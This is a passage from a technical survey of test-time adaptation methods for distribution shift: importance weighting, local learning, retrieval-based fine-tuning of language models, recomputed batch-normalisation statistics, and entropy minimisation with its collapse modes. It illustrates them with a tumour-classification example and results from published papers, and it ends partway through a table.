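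These experiments weighted whole classes, as one would for label shift. There is less evidence on covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the early effect of class weights and found that weighting made almost no difference to accuracy under covariate shift. However, its networks did badly on the shifted test set with or without weights, and the dataset may have been poorly suited to the question.

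### Local learning

Local learning fits a separate model for each test input, whereas importance weighting fits one model for all of them. It finds the training examples most similar to the test input and trains only on those, in effect giving them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The unlabelled test input only determines which labelled examples the model trains on.

Statisticians fitted local regression lines this way in the 1970s. In the line example, halving the width of the window around a test input divides the error caused by the curve's bend by 16. It also halves the number of examples in the window, which doubles the error caused by noise. The best width depends on how much data there is.

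Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik brought the method to neural networks in 1992. They trained a network on handwritten digits, and for each test digit they retrained only its last layer on the training images with the most similar pixels. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that this reached an error rate of 3.3% on a benchmark of postal digits, better than all previous systems, but adds, "Alas the algorithm was quite slow." Three months later, a rival method reached 2.5%. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) applies local learning by training a small network from scratch on each query's nearest neighbours, so that it can follow a function that is smooth in some places and changes rapidly in others.

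### Fine-tuning on retrieved text

In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) applied the idea to language models. (Researchers also use "test-time training" for a different method, self-supervised training on the test input itself.) They indexed the 210 million training texts of the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, books, code and parliamentary debates. For each test text, the system retrieved the 50 most similar training texts and took one gradient step on each (several for long texts), starting with the nearest. It then made its predictions and reset the model. The retrieved texts need no human labels, because each next word serves as the label for the words before it.

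They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. For GPT-2-Large, a model with 774 million parameters, the average over the Pile fell from 1.07 to 0.85. The score fell from 1.95 to 0.51 on computer code but rose slightly, from 0.96 to 1.00, on one collection of books. Putting the retrieved texts into the model's context without training on them barely helped (1.06), though GPT-2 had never learned to use retrieved text.

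The system chose its neighbours using the text it then had to predict, but retrieving with the first half of each text and testing on the second changed the results very little. A more serious problem is that GPT-2 had never trained on most of the Pile, so some of the gain came from new data and not from specialising. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, is the better test because it had trained on all of the Pile. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the study with 20 neighbours instead of 50. The table gives bits per byte after fine-tuning as a percentage of the value before, so figures above 100% mean the model got worse.

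| Text | GPT-2-Large, Hardt and Sun | GPT-2-Large, Zhou and colleagues | GPT-Neo, Hardt and Sun | GPT-Neo, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 59% | 65% | 101% | 113% |
| Computer code | 26% | 27% | 75% | 73% |
| Mathematics | 70% | 72% | 101% | 101% |

GPT-Neo did not improve on mathematics and got worse on parliamentary debates, although the second result rests on only 31 test documents. Most of GPT-2-Large's gain on these two subjects therefore probably came from the new data. On code, however, GPT-Neo improved by about a quarter using texts from its own training set, so new data cannot explain that gain.

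### Many concepts in a small network

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, propose that brief local training helps because even very large models are too small to represent everything in their training data accurately, and the local training frees capacity for what the current input requires.

In their model, an input $x$ has a list of $d_1$ concepts, $\Phi(x)$, of which at most $s$ are active. The right answer is a weighted sum of the active concepts, $f(x)=\langle\Phi(x),w_*\rangle$. The network compresses the concepts into $d_2$ features, $\Psi(x)$. The concepts overlap because $d_2$ is much smaller than $d_1$, yet a single last layer has to decode them all correctly.

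A simple case shows the cost. Suppose each input activates exactly one concept, the network represents each concept by a random direction in its feature space, and the right answer is always 1. One linear layer without a constant term must then satisfy $d_1$ equations with $d_2$ adjustable numbers. Least squares can match only a fraction $d_2/d_1$ of the target on average, which leaves an expected squared error of

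$$1-\frac{d_2}{d_1}.$$

With 4,096 concepts and 512 features, the error is 0.875, hardly better than always answering 0, and more data would not lower it. A layer fitted only to inputs with the same concept as the test input has no error. The example is artificial because a constant term would solve it. But the same interference arises when each concept's right answer is randomly 1 or −1, where a constant term would not help.

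For the general case, Hübotter and colleagues bound the squared error of a layer trained on $k$ neighbours by a multiple of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,s\,\log(d_1/s)}{k},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts hardly matters: with 16 active, going from 4,096 to 8,192 concepts raises the bound by an eighth. The proof makes strong assumptions, though. Inputs with similar features must have similar concepts, a few concepts must be enough to explain the whole neighbourhood, and local training must find a solution that uses only a few.

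### Testing the explanation on ImageNet

Nobody can observe the true concepts, so Hübotter and colleagues approximated them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a dense list of numbers into a much longer list with few non-zero entries. They applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A pretrained network converted each photograph into 512 numbers, and the autoencoder turned these into 4,096 candidate concepts, with 16 active per photograph.

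For each test image, a local classifier was trained on the 50 nearest labelled images, along with a mask that switched off as many concepts as possible. About 180 concepts were active somewhere in a typical neighbourhood, but the mask kept only about 40. The masked classifier was 72.6% accurate, the same as a local classifier trained on the dense features, while classifiers trained on the whole dataset reached 71.3–71.5%. Keeping only the concepts active in the test image gave 71.5%, so the neighbours were needed to identify which concepts mattered.

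This supports the assumption that few concepts are enough locally. There is weaker evidence that ordinary local training also finds such a solution. The masked and dense classifiers gave the same answer for about 89% of images, but the remaining 11% is many times larger than the gain the theory has to explain.

### When specialisation stops paying

If local training helps because models lack capacity, the gain should shrink as models grow. Hübotter and colleagues found this in all three of their scaling studies: digit classifiers with 280 to about 86,000 parameters, ImageNet classifiers with hidden layers of 250 to 4,000 units, and Qwen2.5 language models starting at half a billion parameters. Local training raised the accuracy of a weak digit classifier from 94.5% to 97.6%, and that of a stronger one from 98.6% to 99.0%. With the original ImageNet features, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.4%.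 More training data slightly increased the gain, presumably because it provides closer neighbours.

Local training improves predictions only near the input it targets. When the researchers applied ten of the locally trained digit layers to the whole test set, accuracy averaged 36.4%, much as the weighted line failed on inputs below 2. The system therefore has to retrain for every input, which is slow. With GPT-Neo, Zhou and colleagues needed about 93 seconds per test document on mathematics. A faster alternative is to train a fixed set of specialised layers in advance, one per cluster of training examples, and choose the nearest at test time. This brought Hübotter and colleagues close to the accuracy of local training on handwritten digits, with about the usual amount of computation per prediction.

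On ImageNet, local training improved accuracy but made the model's probabilities worse. The average cross-entropy on test images rose because the model became more confident in wrong answers. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels, and found that local training lowered cross-entropy when they excluded images that both models got wrong. But a deployed system cannot exclude those images, since identifying them requires the labels. A hospital that relies on the model's predicted probability of a tumour could therefore be worse off even if the model makes fewer errors.

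*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) argues that large models are more often limited by a lack of relevant training data than by capacity, especially on unfamiliar inputs. If so, retrieving old examples would add little, and the system would have to generate new ones from the test input. Both explanations may hold, but for different inputs. GPT-Neo's improvement on code fits a shortage of capacity, while GPT-2's much larger improvement mostly reflects a shortage of data.

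Importance weighting and retrieval take their labels from the old environments, so they depend on the change being a covariate shift. If the fourth hospital's scanner gives healthy tissue the colour that tumours had in the old images, the nearest old patches will mostly be tumours, and training on them will make the classifier more certain of the wrong diagnosis.

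## How much can updating a network's statistics repair?

Importance weighting and local learning both need old examples and further training. A much less demanding method needs only the trained network and some new inputs. Many image networks store the averages and variances of their internal signals, and the developer can replace these with values from the new environment without changing the network's weights.

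### What batch normalisation stores

Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels. A channel gives the strength of one feature, such as a dark edge, at every position in the image. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel so that its values have an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat x+\beta.$$

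Here $x$ is one value in the channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which scale and shift the normalized value.

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced this step to speed up training. With it, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images. After training, it uses fixed values estimated from the training data, so its output for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

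These stored values can be badly wrong for new images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images, so normalising turns values of 2 and 6 into −1 and 1. A new scanner produces darker images with less contrast, which changes every value $x$ in the channel to $0.5x+5$. The 2 and the 6 become 6 and 8, and normalising them with the stored statistics gives 1 and 2. The next layer then receives mostly high values, unlike those it was trained on. But the channel's new mean is 7 and its new standard deviation is 1, and normalising with these gives −1 and 1 again. Recomputing the statistics cancels any change that shifts and rescales a whole channel.

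Updating the statistics only partly reverses the effect of noise. If noise adds 12 to the channel's variance of 4, the standard deviation doubles from 2 to 4, and normalizing with the stored statistics produces values with twice the original spread. New statistics restore the overall spread but don't remove the noise, and they shrink the normalized gap between a 2 and a 6 from 2 units to 1.

### Recomputing the statistics

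Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, run the deployed network as if it were still in training:

1. Collect a batch of unlabelled test inputs and pass them through the network as far as the first normalisation layer.
2. Compute each channel's mean and variance over the whole batch, and normalise the channel with them.
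3. Pass the results on, and do the same at every later normalisation layer.
4. Use the network's outputs as predictions for the batch.

The procedure needs no gradients and leaves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ unchanged. Yanghao Li and colleagues had proposed a version in 2016 that used the entire target dataset.

A small batch gives unreliable statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the stored values (subscript $s$) with those from $n$ test images (subscript $t$):

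$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+N}.$$

The developer chooses $N$, the number of test images that the stored statistics count as. If $N$ is 16, the new statistics get a weight $w$ of 6% with one test image, 50% with 16 and 80% with 64. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 test images. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) found the same pattern in recordings of muscle activity, where a low weight on the new statistics worked best at first and a higher one worked best once more data had arrived.

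### Results on distorted images

Both teams tested the method on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. Its usual measure, mean corruption error, divides a model's error rates by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results, so lower is better.

For ResNet-50, a standard image network, Schneider and colleagues lowered this figure from 76.7% to 62.2% by using all 50,000 images with the same distortion, which raised accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. With only eight images the figure fell to 65.0%, and with one image it fell to 71.4%. One image can help because each channel has a value at every position, often thousands in the early layers. Without the stored statistics, the method needed about eight images to do better than the unadapted network. The method improved all 25 standard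 models they tried, often by about 10 points.

Nado and colleagues reached 60.3% with their own ResNet-50 and batches of 100. Computing the statistics once, from the first batch of each distortion, and reusing them for all later batches worked almost as well. A hospital could therefore update the statistics once and then give every patch an answer that doesn't depend on the other patches in its batch.

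Other methods have since improved on these results. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reached 22.0% by also training models on their own predictions, in experiments that included much larger networks. But according to *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026), recomputing the statistics accounts for most of the gain from most test-time adaptation methods on networks with batch normalisation.

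*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports that recomputing the statistics raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by an average of 12.2 percentage points over 75 combinations of distortion and strength. Adding entropy minimisation increased the gain only to 13.3 points. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6% at the greatest strength and from 86.9% to 90.4% at the lowest. The gain was largest for noise, at 25.9 points, even though the method can only partly reverse noise. The gain for weather effects was 4.6 points.

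Accuracy fell in seven of the 75 cases. All seven were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small, such as 0.8 points on slightly brightened images.

### Changes that new statistics do not repair

The method can also lower accuracy when there is no systematic change to correct. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, recomputed ResNet-50's statistics on ordinary ImageNet test images, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.6%. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way, it fell from 63.2% to 60.9%. One cause was that developers randomly crop and flip images during training but not during testing, so the two sets of statistics come from slightly different images. Applying the same random changes while recomputing the statistics prevented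 the loss.

Models trained on very large datasets may gain little from updated statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested two networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Updating the statistics left the smaller network's corruption error almost unchanged and raised the larger one's from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also saw performance drop with a heavily pretrained model, and suggest that its training images already included many similar distortions.

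A change that affects only part of the image causes a different problem, because batch normalisation uses one mean for all positions in a channel. Burns and Steinhardt replaced the outer part of each picture with a black border, leaving a quarter of its area visible. The border changed the channel averages, so using the new statistics also altered the signals from the unchanged centre. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.0% with the stored statistics to 52.5% with the new ones.

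### Networks without batch normalisation

Transformers usually use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. It computes a mean and variance separately for each input, so there are no stored statistics to replace. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) notes that methods that update batch statistics do not directly extend to transformers. *AcTTA* (2026) adds that normalising each input separately makes a network less sensitive to a shift shared by the whole environment.

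Distortions still affect networks that are less sensitive to them. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, another method that treats each image separately. Its corruption error was 72.4%, better than the 76.7% of the batch-normalised version but much worse than the 62.2% that version reached after its statistics were updated. They conclude that distortions also shift the signals in such a network, but in a way that is harder to correct.

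Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, correct the shift just before the final layer. At that point, the network has converted the image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called an embedding, and a linear classifier $\theta$ turns this into scores for the classes. NEO keeps a running average of the embeddings and subtracts it from each one. For equal-sized batches $B_1,B_2,\dots$,

$$\tilde\mu_i=\frac{i-1}{i}\,\tilde\mu_{i-1}+\frac1i\,\mathrm{avg}\big(h(B_i)\big),\qquad \text{scores}=\theta\big(h(x)-\tilde\mu_i\big).$$

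Strictly, the correction should subtract only the change in the average, which requires knowing the average on the training data. Murphy and colleagues avoid needing it by using a result about neural collapse, a pattern that emerges late in training. Embeddings from the same class gather tightly around their class average, and the class averages spread out symmetrically around a common centre. With equally common classes and the usual regularised loss, this centre is theoretically zero, so the new average equals the change.

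Real networks show this pattern only partly, but the approximation worked well. For images with heavy random noise, the cosine similarity between an image's clean and noisy embeddings (1 means the same direction) was −0.44. Subtracting the new average raised it to 0.49, almost as high as the 0.51 reached by subtracting the true change.

With 512 images per distortion, NEO raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%, ahead of seven other methods. Nearly half of this gain came from low-contrast images, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. On a ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation, recentring alone raised accuracy from 23.7% to 25.7%, while recentring and recomputing the batch statistics together raised it to 31.5%. But using both did worse on some distortions. Under one type of noise, accuracy was 21.0% without adaptation, 23.1% with recentring alone and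 13.9% with both.

### How large a shift must be

A sample average has some error, so using it to correct a small shift can do more harm than leaving the shift alone. Jhawar and Wang work out when correction helps in a model with one input and two equally common classes. At the old hospitals, healthy and tumour readings are normally distributed with means $-\mu$ and $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, so the best threshold is 0. At the new hospital, every reading is higher by $\delta$.

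If the developer keeps the threshold at 0, the error rate is

$$R_{\text{keep}}(\delta)=\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta+\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The first term comes from healthy readings that now exceed the threshold, and the second from tumour readings that fall below it.

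Alternatively, the developer can move the threshold to the average of $n$ unlabelled readings. This removes a shift of any size but adds the sampling error of the average, which has variance $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/n$. The $\sigma^2$ comes from variation within each class, and the $\mu^2$ from the chance that a batch contains more of one class than the other.

Near the best threshold, the error rate grows with the square of the distance from it. Keeping the old threshold therefore costs about $c\,\delta^2$ for some constant $c$, and moving it costs about $c\,(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/n$ on average. These are equal when

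$$\delta_c\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Jhawar and Wang prove that there is exactly one such crossing point for every batch size. Keeping the threshold is better below that point, and moving it is better above. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the model matches the earlier darkness example with readings measured from the old boundary of 4, and the lowest possible error is 2.3%.

| Readings in the average | Error after moving the threshold | Shift at which moving becomes better |
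|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 4.0% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.22 |

The approximate formula gives 2.2 for the first row but is accurate for the others. With a single reading, the threshold usually lands inside one of the two classes, so the error is high. This is why Schneider and colleagues give small samples a low weight. In this model, sampling error can also outweigh a small shift, which may be one reason why adaptation can harm mildly distorted images.

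### One average, two explanations

A larger sample reduces the sampling error, but it does not show why the average has changed. Suppose the developer has unlimited readings from the fourth hospital, and their average is 1 instead of 0. The new scanner may have raised every reading by 1. Or the readings for each class may be the same as before, but 75% of the patches now contain tumour, since

$$0.75\times 2+0.25\times(-2)=1.$$

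The table shows the error rate for each explanation and three possible thresholds.

| What happened | Threshold stays at 0 | Threshold moves to 0.5 | Threshold moves to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading rose by 1 | 8.0% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 75% of patches contain tumour | 2.3% | 5.2% | 11.9% |

If the scanner caused the change, moving the threshold to the new average removes all the avoidable error. If tumours have become more common, the same move increases the error fivefold, because 16% of tumour readings lie below 1 and the classifier now misses them. The threshold should have moved the other way. When tumour is more common, a borderline reading is more likely to be tumour, and the best threshold is

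$$t=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx-0.27,$$

with an error of 1.9%. The same average can therefore call for opposite corrections. Jhawar and Wang prove that under pure label shift, moving the threshold to the true average always does worse than leaving it alone.

Mixing old and new statistics might move the threshold only halfway. If the two explanations are equally likely, this gives an average error of 4.4%, compared with 5.1% for keeping the threshold and 7.1% for moving it fully. If the cause is label shift, however, moving it halfway is still worse than keeping it.

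A developer who assumes that one of these two changes has occurred could tell which it was from the full set of readings. In the first case, the readings form two equal humps, at −1 and 3. In the second, the humps are still at −2 and 2, but the upper one is three times as large. Batch normalisation uses only the mean and variance, and applies the same correction in either case.

### Label frequencies outside the benchmarks

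The standard benchmarks largely hide this risk. ImageNet-C has the same number of images from every class under each distortion, so every change in the average comes from the distortion. In Camelyon17, half the patches are labelled as tumour in both training and testing, so the large gain that Gupta and colleagues saw there from updating the statistics is weak evidence of what would happen at a hospital with a different share of tumours.

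Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, tested the method on three photo collections with different disease frequencies, training networks on one collection and testing them on another in six combinations. Recomputing the statistics made ResNet-50 worse in all six, lowering its F1 score (which has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms) by an average of 0.119. A second network's score fell by 0.060 on average, and a third's rose by 0.013. The harm tended to be greater where the label frequencies differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.62. That correlation is only suggestive, because it rests on 18 results from six pairs of collections, which also differed in lighting and background.

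Updating only the early layers is a partial remedy. These layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class. Later layers respond to features of particular classes, so their averages depend more on which classes are present. Burns and Steinhardt tested this on distorted images from a single class, an extreme label shift. Accuracy fell below 50% when they updated all 37 normalisation layers, but stayed high when they left the last 16 unchanged. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) applies the same idea to individual channels and includes tests on diagnosing fatty liver.

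*Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning* (2023) instead presents a method that learns how far to move the statistics. Under label shift, the method learned negative rates, which move the statistics away from the new values. This agrees with the threshold of −0.27 in the example above, but a negative rate would make matters worse if a new scanner had caused the shift.

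## Why does making a model more confident first help and then ruin it?

Recomputing batch statistics leaves the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of each channel unchanged. In *Tent* (short for "test entropy"), Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) also train these two numbers on the test inputs. Because they have no labels, they use the entropy of the model's predictions as a proxy loss. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts all of it on one, so minimising it trains the network to be more confident. They had observed that confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones, and that distorted images make predictions less confident.

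Accuracy usually rises at first. If the shift is severe or training goes on too long, accuracy then falls, and the network may end up giving every input the same answer.

### One step of Tent

1. Before deployment, freeze every weight except $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, and discard the stored means and variances.
2. Pass a batch of $B$ test inputs through the network, using the batch's own statistics.
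3. Output the predictions for this batch.
4. Compute the average entropy of these predictions, where $p_c(x_i)$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ for input $x_i$:

$$L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_c p_c(x_i)\log p_c(x_i).$$

5. Take one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower $L$. The new values take effect with the next batch.

A ResNet-50 averaged 49.9% error on ImageNet-C with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. A network trained on photographs of house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits before adaptation, 10.0% after one pass through the new images and 8.2% after ten.

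In early tests, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% in the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers. It did not help on ImageNetV2, where the shift is real but has no obvious cause. Training all the weights instead of only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ never beat the unadapted model.

### What the entropy gradient does

With two classes, the network outputs a single number $z$, the log-odds of tumour, and the probability of tumour is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The entropy is $H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}=-z$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so

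$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p).$$

A descent step moves $z$ against this gradient, so it raises a positive $z$ and lowers a negative one. This makes each prediction more confident, whether or not it is correct. The step is zero at $z=0$, largest near $|z|=1.54$ (a confidence of 82%), and almost zero for very confident predictions.

A model can always reduce the entropy of a single prediction to zero by putting all the probability on the most likely class. Wang and colleagues rely on shared parameters to prevent this, since one change to $\gamma$ or $\beta$ affects the whole batch. But entropy is also at its minimum of zero when the network gives every input the same class with full confidence.

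The darkness example, with healthy patches around 2 and tumour patches around 6, shows which minimum the training finds. The correct log-odds were $z=a(x-t)$, with slope $a=4$ and boundary $t=4$. Suppose a new scanner raises every reading and the developer trains only $a$ and $t$ to lower the entropy. Each patch above the boundary pushes it down, and each patch below pushes it up. Only patches near the boundary push hard, so the boundary moves towards the side with fewer patches nearby.

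| Scanner adds | Patches marked as tumour before adapting | Direction of the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | Up, into the gap at 5.5 | Nearly all avoidable errors disappear |
| 3 | 92% | Down, away from all the patches | Every patch is marked as tumour |

Making the model more confident stops helping and starts doing harm at a shift of about 2, where the middle of the healthy cluster crosses the old boundary and the model marks 75% of patches as tumour. Recomputing the statistics would cancel this shift, but it usually cancels only part of a real one, and the same reasoning applies to the part that remains.

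The slope $a$ rises in both cases, because a steeper slope makes every prediction more confident. The steeper slope changes no answers, but it distorts the probabilities. When $a$ doubles from 4 to 8, the predicted probability of tumour for a patch half a unit above the boundary rises from 88% to 98% with no new evidence.

### Training on the model's own answers

Entropy minimisation is closely related to training on pseudo-labels. Rusak and colleagues describe a family of methods in which a teacher network labels the test inputs and a student network trains on those labels. A hard pseudo-label is the class to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, and a soft one is the teacher's full set of class probabilities. Entropy minimisation corresponds to using soft pseudo-labels with a teacher that is always identical to the student.

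With a fixed label $q$, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to $z$ is $p-q$, which is zero if $q$ equals the current $p$. Entropy minimisation can change the network only because its pseudo-label changes with the prediction. The table compares the size of each method's gradient with respect to $z$.

| Confidence | Push from entropy | Push from a hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
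| 60% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 82% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Hard labels give the largest gradients where the model is least sure. Entropy gives smaller gradients there, but very confident predictions still have little influence. *Listen, Adapt, Better WER* (2022) describes this problem in speech recognition and reduces it by dividing the network's outputs by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before computing the entropy. With two classes, this moves the largest gradient to $|z|=1.54\,T$, or a confidence of 96% when $T=2$. Corrales and Ríos Insua describe another remedy, a likelihood-ratio loss whose gradient does not vanish for confident predictions.

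Temperature can matter more than the choice of loss. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) tuned the temperature of entropy minimisation and lowered its error from 41.2% to 36.1% on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of the distorted small pictures. Two newer losses reached 36.4% and 37.4% with the same tuning. But the researchers chose the temperature using labelled images with other distortions, and a developer may not have such images.

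They also explain why entropy is a natural choice. Many training losses have the form $f(h)-y\cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's output and $y$ the label. For a given label, the best output satisfies $\nabla f(h)=y$. A network that fits its training data well has nearly reached this point, so $\nabla f(h)$ approximately reproduces the label. Using it as the pseudo-label on new inputs gives the conjugate loss

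$$L_{\text{conj}}=f(h)-\nabla f(h)\cdot h.$$

For cross-entropy, $f(h)=\log\sum_c e^{h_c}$ and $\nabla f(h)$ is the list of predicted probabilities, so the conjugate loss is the entropy of those probabilities. For a classifier trained with squared loss, the conjugate loss is $-\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$.

Goyal and colleagues arrived at the same two losses by experiment, using labels to train a small network to act as the best possible adaptation loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the learned loss looked like entropy with a temperature, and for one trained with squared loss, it looked like a negative square. Entropy therefore suits ordinary classifiers, as long as the source model is still roughly right about the new inputs.

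Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, prove that conjugate labels work in a simple case. Two equally common classes form clusters around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the predictor, the sign of $w\cdot x$, starts out better than chance. Under squared loss, each conjugate step multiplies the ratio between the useful part of $w$ (along $\mu$) and the useless part by a constant greater than 1, so $w$ soon points in the best direction. With hard labels and no noise, training can get stuck at $w\cdot\mu=1$ with the useless part still in $w$, because the predictions then equal their pseudo-labels. For entropy, they prove slower improvement on noiseless data.

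However, the predictor in these proofs has no constant term, so it always gives $x$ and $-x$ opposite answers and cannot collapse to giving every input the same class. The proofs therefore explain how confidence training can help, but not how it causes collapse.

### Rewarding a variety of answers

One way to make collapse less attractive is to change the loss. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, introduced SHOT, which freezes the final classifier and trains the rest of the network on the whole set of target inputs. It adds a diversity term to the average entropy:

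$$L=\underbrace{\mathbb E_x\big[H(p(x))\big]}_{\text{each answer confident}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k}\hat p_k\log\hat p_k}_{\text{answers varied overall}}.$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the average predicted probability of class $k$. Predicting the same class with full confidence for every input gives $L=0$. Fully confident predictions spread evenly over $K$ classes give $L=-\log K$, which is lower, so predicting a single class is no longer a minimum.

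The table shows average accuracy on three collections of object images. Office contains pictures of office objects. In VisDA-C, a model trained on computer-generated images must recognise objects in photographs.

| | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 79.3% | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy only | 83.5% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and diversity | 87.3% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
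| Full SHOT | 88.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |

On Office-Home, minimising entropy alone made the model worse, while adding the diversity term produced a gain of about 10 points instead. The full method also trains on pseudo-labels. It averages the features for each class in the target data, then gives each input the label of the class with the nearest average.

The diversity term assumes that the classes are about equally common. If a tenth of a hospital's patches contain tumour, confident and correct answers give $L=-0.33$, while confidently marking half the patches as tumour gives $-0.69$. Minimising $L$ therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answers.

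### Two phases

Until 2024, the usual explanation for Tent's success was that a model's confident predictions are mostly right and that learning from them improves the others. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this on ImageNet photographs with a medium level of random noise. They set some images aside for testing and ran Tent on the rest for up to 1,000 steps, which raised accuracy on the held-out images by 12.38 percentage points. Then they removed every image that the model had initially classified correctly, 45% of the total, and repeated the adaptation. Accuracy still rose by 10.50 points. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain was 7.88 points.

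So the model improved by becoming more confident about images it had got wrong. The darkness example doesn't explain this, because its misclassified patches are healthy ones just above the boundary, and becoming more confident about them moves the boundary the wrong way. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its network has far more shared parameters than the darkness example, so a step that makes the model more confident in one wrong answer can still improve the features for other images. The result may not carry over to a task with two classes.

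Press and colleagues' explanation is that entropy minimisation tightens clusters of embeddings. They ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three collections of distorted images and tracked the embeddings just before the final layer. Accuracy rose and then fell, with the turning point varying between datasets. The clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases in both phases. In the first phase, they stayed close to the average embeddings of the original classes, and tighter clusters were associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). In the second, they drifted away from those averages, and accuracy fell more where they had drifted further (a correlation of −0.79).

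Drift plausibly causes the errors, though these correlations do not prove it. The final classifier learned its boundaries from the original embeddings and stays fixed during adaptation. While the new clusters remain near the old ones, tightening them moves stray images onto the correct side of a boundary. Once the clusters have drifted away, an entire cluster can lie on the wrong side. Press and colleagues also used the number of changed predictions to estimate accuracy without labels.

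### Why some shifts lead to collapse

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace the collapse in the second phase to a bias that exists before adaptation. A shift in the inputs can push much of one class's cluster across the fixed decision boundary, so that the model predicts some classes too often. Entropy minimisation then treats the merged cluster as one class and tightens it. They compared the share of the most affected class before and after adaptation, using networks with group normalisation.

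| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 2 to 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 2 to 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

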